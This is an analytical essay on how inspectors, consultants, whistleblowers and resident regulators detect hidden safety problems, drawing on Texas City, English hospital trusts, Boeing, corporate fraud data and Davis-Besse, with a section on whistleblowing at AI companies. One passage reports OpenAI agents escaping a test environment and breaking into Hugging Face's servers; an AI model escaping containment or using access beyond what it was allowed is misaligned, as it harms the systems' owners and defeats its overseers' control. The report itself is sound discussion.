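On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Consultants had recorded the workers' fears just before it happened, according to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates such accidents.

In late 2004, the refinery's manager asked for the "brutal facts" about the site's culture and management. Consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112, including the site's leaders and 69 supervisors. In January 2005 they reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". They told the managers they had never seen such intense worry among the people "closest to the valve".

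Employees told the consultants that BP rewarded production and staying within budget above all else. They thought managers paid too much attention to seat belts and too little to the danger of an explosion. The trade magazine ISHN reports that, in the same survey, injured workers often felt BP had blamed them instead of looking for deeper causes. Senior contractors pointed out many hazards that they said would not be found at other plants in the area. Their view is especially valuable because, unlike most BP employees, they could compare the plant with others.

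The head of BP's refining business heard a more positive account when visiting the site in July 2004, six months before the Telos report. Managers there reported a "best ever" rate of recordable injuries. They mentioned a fire and other breakdowns, but presented them largely as matters of reliability and cost, and they had no plan to deal with the decline in process safety.

The refinery's managers accepted the Telos report, and in February 2005 they presented its main points, including the concerns about worn equipment and budget cuts, to two senior BP executives. BP had ordered a 25% cut in the refinery's capital budget for 2005, and the refinery's manager had won back less than half of that money. BP's executives considered intervening further but did not, because injury rates had improved. On March 15, the site's business plan warned that the refinery would likely "kill someone in the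 next 12-18 months". Two days later, in the week before the refinery exploded, the manager summarized the Telos results for the supervisors and added that the year's safety performance "may be the best ever".

BP therefore failed to act on problems at Texas City that had already been detected. Two months was too short to rebuild an aging refinery but long enough to move people out of danger, and BP had left occupied trailers too close to the unit that exploded. The findings that the board quotes from Telos are general, and none of them singles out that unit or the trailers.

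The consultants wrote their report before the explosion, so hindsight cannot have influenced it, although the board chose which parts to quote afterwards. The problem was also fairly visible. Three workers had died at the site in 2004, and in November its leaders had shown all the supervisors a slide that read "Texas City is not a safe place to work". Much of the workforce already knew what Telos recorded, but the head of refining had not learned it on the July visit.

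### Fourteen English hospital trusts

In 2013, the British government asked Bruce Keogh, the medical director of the NHS in England, to investigate 14 hospital trusts that had recorded unusually high death rates for two years in a row. Each trust ran one or more hospitals. Keogh describes the method in detail in *Review into the quality of care and treatment* (2013).

Analysts first compiled everything the health service knew about each trust, so that the visitors arrived with questions to pursue. Teams of 15 to 20 people then spent two or three days there. They included senior doctors and managers, as well as patients, junior doctors and student nurses, whom their counterparts at the trust could talk to more easily. The teams walked round the wards, held about 70 focus groups with staff across the 14 trusts, and heard from some 750 members of the public at open meetings. They later returned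 once or twice without notice.

Some trusts told their staff what to say to the visitors. Keogh calls this "ill conceived" because the teams easily exposed it, but he could not have known about any briefings that worked. The unannounced visits also revealed that trusts had tried to fill staffing gaps for the planned visit.

The teams found problems at all 14 trusts, some so urgent that managers had to act at once, for example by closing operating theaters. At Burton, staff on certain wards were working 12 days in a row. At East Lancashire, nobody had investigated a high number of stillbirths in March 2013 or told the board about them. Figures compiled before the visits had shown no sign of a nursing shortage at eight of the trusts, but the reported numbers did not match the staff actually on shift, and the teams often found too few nurses on the wards.

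The government put 11 of the 14 trusts into "special measures", according to its announcement, *Jeremy Hunt sets out plans to tackle mediocrity and inadequate leadership*. Hunt, the health secretary, complained to Parliament that the Care Quality Commission had previously rated half of the 14 as compliant with basic standards (Parallel Parliament, *Hospital Mortality Rates*, 2013). Keogh concluded that his teams had found problems that other reviews had missed.

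Many of those problems, such as unchecked equipment, were matters of fact and are hard to dispute. It is less certain that the 14 trusts were worse than others, because the teams did not visit any hospitals with normal death rates for comparison, and Keogh accepts that every NHS hospital has such problems to some extent. Even so, the teams did not raise an urgent alarm everywhere, and found nothing at the George Eliot and Medway trusts that they had to escalate immediately.

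They also passed on at least one allegation that another inspection did not support. At Burton, someone claimed that staff were not completing death certificates properly. The team could not check this serious complaint themselves, so they sensibly referred it to the Care Quality Commission, whose inspectors checked and found the trust's record-keeping in order.

The reviewers also found that junior staff were less willing to speak in focus groups that included senior staff, and that doctors tended to dominate groups that mixed professions. Employees often approached the teams to explain their worries in private. Most reviewers considered two days the minimum for a visit and would have preferred three.

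### More than 250 interviews at Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, and in 2020 Congress ordered an outside review of Boeing's safety culture. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), selected a panel of experts from government and industry, which began work in March 2023 and reported in February 2024. The assessment was longer and more thorough than most, although the interviews took only 11 weeks.

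The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* drew on more than 4,000 pages of company documents and seven surveys, some of which came from trade unions. The panel also held over 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA employees. The Boeing interviewees worked at six sites and ranged from assembly workers to a member of the board.

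Boeing had a good deal of influence over the process. It arranged the logistics of the interviews, and every request for documents went through its two contacts. Some interviewees said the company's lawyers had briefed them beforehand. The panel's members had also signed nondisclosure agreements, which prevented them from using assistants to review the documents and from publishing anything Boeing considered proprietary.

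Even so, the panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Boeing's written procedures reflected the international standards for managing safety, but many employees could not explain what the procedures were for. Employees doubted that the company's confidential reporting system, Speak Up, was really anonymous. They preferred to take concerns to their managers, and the panel could not establish whether managers recorded and resolved these concerns systematically. In some cases, a manager who decided people's pay might also investigate their complaints.

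The panel was particularly worried about the roughly 1,000 Boeing employees who approve designs and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganized their management to protect them from pressure, but the panel thought managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. Koenig (2024), reporting for the Associated Press, highlighted these employees' doubts that they could raise problems safely, a fear Boeing whistleblowers had also described.

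On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused door opening, came off a 737 MAX 9 in flight. The review was already under way by then, according to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in 'Boeing's Safety Journey'*. The experts had not predicted that failure, and Congress had not asked them to examine particular incidents. They acknowledge that the quality problems that became public during their work "amplified" their concerns, so hindsight may have sharpened the wording of the final report.

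The number of interviews probably made up for some of Boeing's influence. In the earlier example of a frightened organization, 15 interviews had a 14% chance of uncovering a problem, but 250 would have about a 92% chance. The gap the panel found was also one that nearly every employee could describe from experience.

### Why the cases cannot give a miss rate

Visitors missed the problem in four of these seven cases, but that is not a reliable estimate of how often visits miss problems. Most organizations with a serious problem never become known, and these did because people died, a reporter hid a camera or a government ordered a public report.

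Suppose 1,000 organizations have a serious problem, and visitors detect it at 600 of them and miss it at 400, a miss rate of 40%. Some of the 600 then fix the problem, so only 1% of that group suffer a disaster, compared with 5% of the 400. That makes 6 disasters where visitors had detected the problem and 20 where they had missed it. Someone who studied only the disasters would find a miss rate of 77% (20 of 26), almost twice the true rate.

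The selection of cases can also distort the picture in the other direction. A panel that finds serious faults at a famous company makes the news, while a visit that wrongly clears an obscure one gets no attention unless something goes wrong later. False alarms are even harder to find in case reports, because hardly anyone writes about a consultant who warned of an explosion that didn't happen. The cases can prove that something is possible, for example that a hospital can receive 100 official visits in a year while its staff abuse patients.

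### Comparing visits to the same organization

Simply comparing the failures with the successes is not very informative, because the visits differ in many ways, including the type of site (such as a refinery or a clothing factory) and the type of visitor (such as inspectors or executives on a goodwill tour). Comparing what different people found at the same organization is fairer, and this is possible in four of the cases.

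| Organization | Who missed the problem | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Theranos | CMS inspectors in 2013, who saw only the ordinary instruments | FDA inspectors in 2015, who came unannounced and examined the company's own technology |
| Texas City | The head of BP's refining business, who heard a presentation by managers | Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 |
| English hospital trusts | The Care Quality Commission, which rated half of the 14 as compliant | Keogh's teams, who had studied the data, talked to staff at length and returned unannounced |
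| Whorlton Hall | Officials who made at least 100 visits in a year | An undercover reporter with a camera |

In each pair, the people who found the problem got closer to the everyday work or to those who did it. They also usually came later, when there was more reason for suspicion, which may partly explain their success.

In all three successful assessments, the visitors already had reason to suspect a problem. Workers had died at Texas City, patients were dying at unusual rates in the 14 trusts, and two Boeing airliners had crashed. Suspicion gives visitors a reason to keep asking after the first reassuring answer. After the explosion at Texas City, federal workplace inspectors found more than 300 willful violations there, compared with three willful and 82 serious violations in the previous 20 years. Before the explosion, they had made only one planned inspection of process safety at the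 refinery, in 1998.

But finding a problem is less impressive when the visitor already suspected one, because a visitor who condemned every suspect organization without looking would often be right. Suspicion is also useless if nobody passes it on. Whorlton Hall received a "good" rating a year after a critical inspection in 2015.

Being free to move around a site mattered most when the problem was in a particular place. The Theranos inspectors needed to enter another room, and Keogh's teams needed to count the nurses on the wards. The managers on the Deepwater Horizon toured the rig but learned nothing useful about the well, because they were not looking for that kind of hazard. At Boeing, the experts could find out by talking to people that they distrusted the reporting system, even though the company arranged the meetings.

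The choice of interviewees also limits what a visit can reveal. Telos heard from so many people at Texas City that managers could hardly have steered the result. At Whorlton Hall, more interviews with current staff might have revealed little, because the people with the most reason to tell the truth were the patients, their relatives and workers who had left.

There is less evidence about the effect of confidentiality. Employees at the hospitals Keogh reviewed clearly wanted it, because they sought out the reviewers in private. Neither the Chemical Safety Board's account of the Telos survey nor the Boeing panel's description of its methods mentions a promise of confidentiality, so these cases cannot show how much difference confidentiality made.

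The length of the visit does not explain which of these visits found the problem. Keogh's teams needed only a few days at each trust, while inspectors permanently posted at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio overlooked severe corrosion. What the organization wanted from the visit may be a better guide. Ali Enterprises needed a certificate to show its customers, and the crew of the Deepwater Horizon was expecting a prize. The manager at Texas City had asked for bad news, and the visitors gave it to him.

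## What whistleblowers reveal that visitors do not

Few managers ask for bad news as the one at Texas City did, so in most organizations it comes out only if someone inside volunteers it. A whistleblower is a current or former employee who reports wrongdoing to someone who might act on it, inside or outside the organization. Whistleblowers have usually watched the work for months when no visitor was there, so comparing their record with that of auditors and inspectors gives some idea of what visitors miss. The best data for that comparison concern fraud.

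### Who uncovers corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined who detected all the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It concluded that investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, were not enough to detect fraud without employees, journalists and the regulators of particular industries.

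The first column in the table comes from an early version of *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, which covers companies with more than $750 million in assets. The second is a rough calculation based on a later estimate by the same three economists, in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), that only a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times.

| Who revealed the fraud | Share of detected frauds | Rough share of all frauds |
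|---|---|---|
| Employees | 19% | 6% |
| Industry regulators | 16% | 5% |
| Auditors | 14% | 5% |
| Journalists | 14% | 5% |
| SEC | 6% | 2% |
| Others | 31% | 10% |
| Nobody | | 67% |

The estimate of a third comes from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had audited the fraudulent energy company Enron. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors and came under much closer scrutiny, which exposed frauds already under way. Suppose 9% of companies were cheating, whoever audited them, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. Then 9% of those clients would be caught. If only 3% of other companies were caught over the same period, two thirds of the frauds at those other companies must have stayed hidden.

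The extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds too, so Dyck and colleagues describe their estimate of undetected fraud as a lower bound. They also estimate that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The comparison depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, ordinary detection catches a larger share of fraud than the comparison suggests.

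On these figures, auditors reveal about one fraud in 20, although they return every year and can inspect the accounts. The figures somewhat understate their contribution. Whoever exposes a fraud first gets the credit, even if the auditors would have found it a month later, and a fraud that an auditor prevents is not in the data. Employees as a group do only slightly better, even though a large company has thousands of them on site all year. Most people who know about a fraud evidently say nothing in public.

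Employees have good reason to keep quiet. Business Ethics (2010) quotes economists' conclusion that employees "seem to lose from whistle blowing". The exception is employees who can bring a *qui tam* suit, in which someone with evidence that a company cheated the government receives a share of the money recovered.

Official watchdogs can also improve. People with an explicit duty to look for fraud uncovered 35% of the cases before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the rules on corporate accounts in 2002, and slightly more than half afterward.

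Tips matter more in the smaller frauds that employees commit against their employers. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collected 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories for *Occupational Fraud 2026*. Tips exposed 43% of them, according to Folsom Local News' *84% of fraudsters show at least one behavioral red flag* (2026), and more than half of the tips came from employees. CFO Brew reports that tips uncovered almost three times as many frauds as internal audits, the next most common method. External auditors, who are more like visitors, therefore found even fewer. But a typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, so the tips often came late.

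The association's members had investigated every case, and companies often call in an investigator because of a tip, so the share attributed to tips may be too high. Like the American corporate frauds, these cases had all been detected.

Fraud is also easier to recognize as wrong than many hazards are, so fraud cases probably make whistleblowers look more useful than they would be against those hazards. An accountant who sees a colleague inventing sales knows that it is wrong, but people don't report a hazard that has come to seem normal to them, as the O-ring damage did at NASA.

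### What employees knew at Theranos and Boeing

Erika Cheung and Tyler Shultz were recent graduates working at Theranos in December 2013, when federal inspectors toured its ordinary instruments but did not see the company's own analyzers. Cheung ran tests on those analyzers. She saw them repeatedly fail quality control, in which staff measure a sample whose true value they already know, and she saw colleagues discard inconvenient readings as outliers. Shultz noticed that repeated tests of the same blood could give very different results. He took his concerns to the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and her deputy replied scornfully.

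Cheung and Shultz knew no more about laboratories than a federal inspector, but they could enter the room where the tests were run, and they had seen enough tests to know which readings were missing from the final data. A visitor who watched one successful test would have had no reason to ask about the others. Cheung and Shultz both left in 2014. Cheung wrote to the federal agency the following year, before the inspection that found patients in immediate jeopardy. She could not have shut the laboratory, but without her complaint the inspectors might not have known where to look.

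Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the Boeing factory that built the 737 MAX. In June 2018, four months before the first crash, he wrote to the head of the 737 program that tired employees were making mistakes under pressure to catch up with the schedule. He recommended stopping the production line. Pierson had watched overtime and unfinished work build up for months, whereas a visitor would have seen only a busy factory. John Barnett, a quality manager at another Boeing plant, reported that it had lost track of defective parts, and the FAA later confirmed some of what he said. A visitor touring the plant would have had trouble noticing that parts were missing.

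A whistleblower can be right that an organization is under dangerous strain without knowing which accident it will cause. Official investigators blamed the two crashes mainly on the design of the flight-control software, a flaw Pierson's warning did not identify. He has argued that production faults may have contributed. His description of the factory better fits the door plug failure of January 2024, because workers there had not refitted the bolts that hold the plug in place.

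### Why a lack of complaints is weak evidence

Most whistleblowers first report a problem inside their organization, often through a hotline or web form. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzed nearly two million of these internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. According to a summary by U4, an anti-corruption research center, companies with more reports faced fewer and smaller lawsuits and government fines.

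*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the researchers' own summary, compares a well-run company to a family whose teenager brings problems to the dinner table. They think a high number of reports is a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems before they end up in court.

The study does not prove that encouraging reports prevents lawsuits. Good managers may both welcome complaints and obey the law, and the researchers noted in an article for NAVEX (2018) that companies that used their reporting systems more were typically older and more profitable. NAVEX sells these systems and supplied the data, so it has an interest in the result. But someone judging a company from outside does not need to know the cause, only that companies with many reports tend to have less legal trouble.

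The same article says many executive teams told the researchers their goal was zero reports. A company can easily achieve that by not telling employees about the reporting system, or by making them uncomfortable with it. The article also cites a 2014 survey in which nearly 30% of managers said their company actively discouraged whistleblowing.

The number of reports depends on how many problems there are and how willing people are to report them. Suppose a sound company has five incidents a year worth reporting, and its employees report each with a probability of 40%. The chance of a year without reports is 0.6^5, or about 8%. Now suppose a dysfunctional company has 20 such incidents, but its employees are frightened and report each with a probability of only 5%. Its chance of a year without reports is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

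In this example, a year without complaints is 4.6 times as likely at the dysfunctional company as at the sound one. If 30% of companies are dysfunctional, such a year raises the probability that a company is dysfunctional to about 66%. But if employees at both companies would report 20% of incidents, it would lower that probability to under 2%. A visitor therefore cannot interpret an empty complaints log without some idea of whether staff would have used it. Boeing employees doubted that their reporting system was anonymous, so a fall in reports there would not have been reassuring.

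A visitor also has to ask for the right log, because tips arrive by several routes. In the ACFE survey of fraud examiners, 46% of tips came through web forms, 34% by email and only 23% by telephone (some people used more than one route). It would be even more useful to see what happened after each report, including whether anyone investigated it and whether the person who made it still works there.

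### When whistleblowers are wrong

Whistleblowers can misunderstand what they see, especially if they see only part of an operation. They may also resent a manager, want a financial reward, or remember supporting evidence better than contrary evidence. In 2024, the Boeing engineer Sam Salehpour told the Senate that the company had taken shortcuts when joining sections of the 787's fuselage, which could make the aircraft wear out early. Boeing replied that its tests showed no such danger. Investigators might settle that disagreement by measuring the gaps between sections and testing the joints, but not by questioning Salehpour about his motives.

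An allegation can be true even if the employee making it has a grievance. Some employees have a grievance because their employer punished them for reporting a problem.

The size of an organization also affects how much the existence of a whistleblower reveals. Suppose that each year one employee in 1,000 at a sound company makes a serious allegation that turns out to be wrong. A company with 200 employees has an 18% chance of at least one such allegation in a year, but a company with 5,000 employees has more than a 99% chance. The mere existence of a whistleblower at a very large company is therefore almost no evidence of a problem. An allegation is stronger evidence if it is specific enough to check and if people who have not spoken to each other say the same thing.

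Second-hand reports, which investigators often treat as gossip, may deserve more attention. In an article on NAVEX's website, Welch writes that the company's data show these reports to be more credible than people used to think. One possible reason is that someone who heard about a problem from a frightened colleague has less to fear from reporting it.

A whistleblower's predictions are also different from an account of what the whistleblower saw. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, quit in September 2026 after warning that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that American lawmakers called for new rules in response. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), the speaker of the New York City Council asked him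 to testify and urged other AI whistleblowers to do the same. Coxon's work presumably gave him a better view of the technology than most people have, but his warning is a forecast, which outsiders can debate without having worked at Anthropic. They would learn more about the company's safety culture from an account of something that happened inside it.

### Speaking up at AI companies

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which could be most of their wealth. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in *Vox* that May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized and said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. The company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. While the agreements were in force, outsiders could not take a lack of public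 criticism from former staff as a good sign.

The following month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Several signed it anonymously. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks of AI come from things that no law forbids. They asked the companies to stop suppressing criticism about risks and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization. They also asked the companies to protect employees who went public after other channels had failed.

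OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns later in 2024. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was still the only company in its index to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Outsiders can check what a company promises by reading its published policy, but an evaluator has to ask employees to learn whether they believe the promise.

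California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some of these employees, namely those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most advanced AI models. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company who has authority over them or the power to investigate. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" connected with a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and update those who use it on the investigation.

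The law might not protect an engineer who thinks managers have become careless but cannot point to a specific danger. It also does not protect disclosures to an outside evaluator, so someone who confides in one during a site visit has to rely on the company's permission or on other laws.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

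OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not say what the three had disclosed or link the dismissals to METR (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

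Korbak says that OpenAI told him, verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The three say in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation and that Korbak made every effort to follow them. They deny leaking information about a new model design to the press.

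Their accounts of the other two cases have little to do with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems easy to monitor. He says that senior people supported this and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang says that OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. She says she had received that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it to the executive within minutes.

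Later reports added to OpenAI's side of the story. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal account in which security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI considered Signal an unapproved app but said that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs, and that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

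A company in that position has a legitimate reason to be strict about secrets, and disappearing messages make it harder to check what someone shared. But people who discuss sensitive matters also use such messages as an ordinary precaution. An outsider who doesn't know what was in the messages or what the policies were at the time can't tell whether OpenAI punished serious misconduct or applied unclear rules to people it found inconvenient.

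In 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner later said that the supposed leak was a safety document he had shared with outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive.

### What a dismissal does to later interviews

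OpenAI's reasons for dismissing the three affect their former colleagues' candor less than what those colleagues believe about the dismissals. Morrison and Milliken described how employees connect a colleague's objection with a missed promotion, whether or not one caused the other. OpenAI fired the person who had dealt most closely with the outside investigators and did not publicly explain what he had done wrong. An employee invited to speak to the next evaluator could reasonably decide to say as little as possible.

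Korbak and two colleagues say in their letter that the dismissals have made people at OpenAI afraid to speak. They know the staff well but are parties to the dispute, and nobody has published a before-and-after survey that could test the claim. Some employees may have become more outspoken. The three also mention that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition about the pace of AI development, which means many were willing to take a public position on safety before the dismissals. Skilled AI researchers can also find another job more easily than most refinery workers.

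Even a moderate loss of candor would matter, because the people with the most to tell an evaluator are likely those who work on safety and feel the threat most directly. Suppose that half of an organization's safety researchers know about a serious problem, and an evaluator interviews ten of the researchers, chosen at random. If 30% of those who know would mention it, the chance that the evaluator hears about it is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%. If only 10% would, the chance falls to about 40%.

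That makes a clean result weaker evidence of safety. With a 30% prior probability of a serious problem and a 10% false alarm rate, ten interviews that turn up nothing would lower the probability to about 9% before the loss of candor but only to about 22% after it. An evaluator who did not know that staff had become more guarded would be too reassured by the interviews.

An evaluator's promise not to name anyone may not restore much of the lost candor, because the evaluator cannot stop a company from searching its own message logs or asking employees to unlock their phones. Clear written rules would probably help more. The three former employees asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with external safety organizations. Such rules would also benefit the company, because employees who know exactly what is secret can speak freely about everything else.

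Evaluators can also interview people who have left, as the review of Whorlton Hall recommended. Korbak, Wang and Balesni no longer work at OpenAI, so they can't lose their jobs there for speaking. But they may still have confidentiality obligations, and they have a public quarrel with the company, so an evaluator should look for documents or other witnesses to support what they say.

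## Whether longer presence sees more

Outsiders can learn more of what whistleblowers know by staying longer. Researchers have tried this in hospitals, and American regulators have done it for decades at nuclear plants and large banks.

### Watching hospitals at work

In *Culture and behaviour in the English National Health Service* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Baker and colleagues studied English health care after a scandal at Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust where catastrophic failures of care had gone unnoticed. Between 2010 and 2012, they spent more than 650 hours observing hospital wards, emergency units and general practices. They interviewed 197 people there, from board members to frontline clinicians, and 107 senior figures by telephone.

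Almost all of these people were firmly committed to safe care, so a visitor who asks staff whether they care about safety will hear much the same answer at good and bad hospitals. The observers saw bigger differences in how staff behaved. In many places staff were kind to patients and followed hygiene rules, while elsewhere they were harried or rude. Both kinds of care could exist in the same organization, so a visitor who sees only two wards may misjudge the rest.

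Dixon-Woods and colleagues also noticed that managers gathered information in two ways. "Problem-sensing" managers looked for weaknesses by listening to patients and staff, shadowing employees, briefly swapping jobs and dropping in on wards unannounced. "Comfort-seeking" managers wanted reassurance and were preoccupied with showing outside bodies that they complied with the rules. They could dismiss criticism from staff as "whining", and tended to blame quality problems on frontline workers, who blamed understaffing and poor systems. A visitor could look for that disagreement by asking managers and nurses separately why something recently went wrong.

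Some of the problem-sensing methods are themselves short visits. Unlike an accreditor who comes every three years, a manager who drops in on a ward every week can compare one day with another.

The study also differed less from a short visit than you might expect from its 650 hours. The researchers divided that time among seven cases, so each got about 93 hours, or roughly two and a half working weeks for one person. Keogh's teams of 15 to 20 people spent two or three days at each troubled hospital trust, which comes to between 240 and 480 person-hours per trust if they worked eight-hour days. A large team can see more wards, but a lone observer who spreads the hours over several months is more likely to see what happens when the ward is short of staff.

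Dixon-Woods and colleagues did not test whether their observations predicted harm at particular hospitals. They did find lower death rates at trusts where staff felt better supported, but that result came from staff surveys.

### Ethnography in a hurry

Health services often want answers sooner than a long study can provide, so some researchers do "rapid ethnography", with fieldwork lasting days or weeks. *Quick and dirty?* (Vindrola-Padros and Vindrola-Padros, 2017) reviewed 26 articles about such studies in health care. The findings were often useful for policy and practice. But many researchers described their methods poorly, especially their data analysis, and did not consider how their own background and presence might have affected what they saw.

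*Rapid ethnographies in the NHS* (2022) describes an older criticism that early rapid methods relied too much on structured field guides and left little room for chance discoveries. The offshore toolkit's scoring spreadsheet has the same drawback, because a visitor with a list of items to score in three hours has little time to ask about anything odd that is not on it.

The review does not establish how much researchers miss by leaving early, because that would require short and long studies of the same sites. Researchers on long projects could find out with little extra work by writing down their conclusions after three days, three weeks and six months. Ofsted did something similar within a single day when it recorded its inspectors' views at mid-morning and again at the end of the day.

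### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, began posting inspectors at them permanently in the late 1970s. These resident inspectors check maintenance, operations, radiation protection and emergency planning, and specialists from regional offices and headquarters come for particular inspections. The NRC limits how long a resident can stay at one plant so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect. It also expects a senior regional manager to visit each plant at least every two years, partly to check that the inspectors remain objective.

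Even a resident inspector sees only part of what goes on at a plant. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a plant typically produces several thousand reports a year on conditions that need attention. Inspectors can follow up only some of them, so they concentrate on the equipment that matters most for safety.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a cracked tube and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining held back the pressurized water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the lid might have lasted another 2 to 13 months.

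The corrosion had gone on for at least four years with resident inspectors on site. GAO lists several signs that the NRC knew about. Unexplained leakage from the cooling system was about 0.06 gallons a minute before mid-1998, rose to as much as 0.8, and settled between 0.15 and 0.25 after a repair in 1999. Boric acid coated the air coolers in the reactor building, which workers had seldom needed to clean before but cleaned 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Filters that normally lasted a month kept clogging, and from May 1999 they collected rust.

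Residents were better placed than visitors to notice all this. Workers cleaned the coolers 17 times between November 1998 and May 1999, about once every 11 or 12 days, so a visitor on site for three days would have had about a one in four chance of being there for a cleaning. There were only 11 cleanings over the next two years, so the chance would have fallen to about one in 20. However, a visitor who asked for the maintenance records could have learned about all 28 cleanings in an afternoon.

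The deposits on the reactor lid itself were visible whenever the plant shut down to refuel. In spring 2000, the company's report described red and brown boric acid, colors that indicate corroding steel. A company official told GAO that he had shown one of the two resident inspectors a report with photographs. The inspector did not remember this but had no reason to doubt the official, and said he would not have thought the deposits significant anyway.

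The NRC's own *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* reached a similar conclusion. To work out what was happening, someone had to connect three facts: water had been leaking from an unknown source for years, steel was corroding somewhere, and the company's explanation for the acid on the reactor lid was weak. By spring 2000, the resident inspectors knew most or all of these facts.

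### Why the residents did not act

All the inspectors the task force interviewed said they had no training in boric acid corrosion. The company also had an explanation for each symptom. It blamed leaks from flanges above the lid and a leaking relief valve, which did account for much of the leakage until the 1999 repair. Workers found no leaks when they checked the flanges that year, but many people at the plant kept blaming the flanges.

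The senior resident knew in 2000 that there was boric acid on the lid, but he did not investigate or tell his supervisor. His knowledge of the plant made him less suspicious. The year before, he had reviewed its program for controlling boric acid corrosion and thought well of it, so he expected the company to deal with the deposits properly.

The company did not remove all the acid, but it announced in its newsletter that workers had successfully cleaned the lid. Its internal auditors praised the cleaning without looking at the lid or the videotapes.

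The symptoms had also become routine. The plant treated cleaning the coolers as ordinary maintenance, an example of the normalization of deviance. NRC regional staff discussed the symptoms in their daily meetings for about three years. In 1999, NRC inspectors called the rust and clogged filters a "distraction to plant personnel". The leakage was easier to ignore because it remained below the legal limit of one gallon a minute.

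The NRC was also short of staff. For about a year from November 1998, while the symptoms were increasing, Davis-Besse had only one resident inspector. The NRC spent 1,422 hours inspecting the plant in 1999, compared with an average of 2,558 at similar plants in the region, because it considered the company a good performer and was busy with plants that seemed to be in worse trouble. The good rating therefore led to less inspection, which made it harder to discover that the rating was wrong.

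Visiting inspectors did no better. One watched tests on the reactor lid in April 2000, the same week the company filmed the deposits there, and later remembered nothing unusual. In February 2001, inspectors reviewing how the plant handled its problems saw summaries of reports about the acid but did not select those reports for closer review. They also commented favorably on employees' freedom to raise concerns. The task force later learned that the company's ombudsman had apparently not followed the proper procedure in handling a concern about how thoroughly workers had cleaned the lid.

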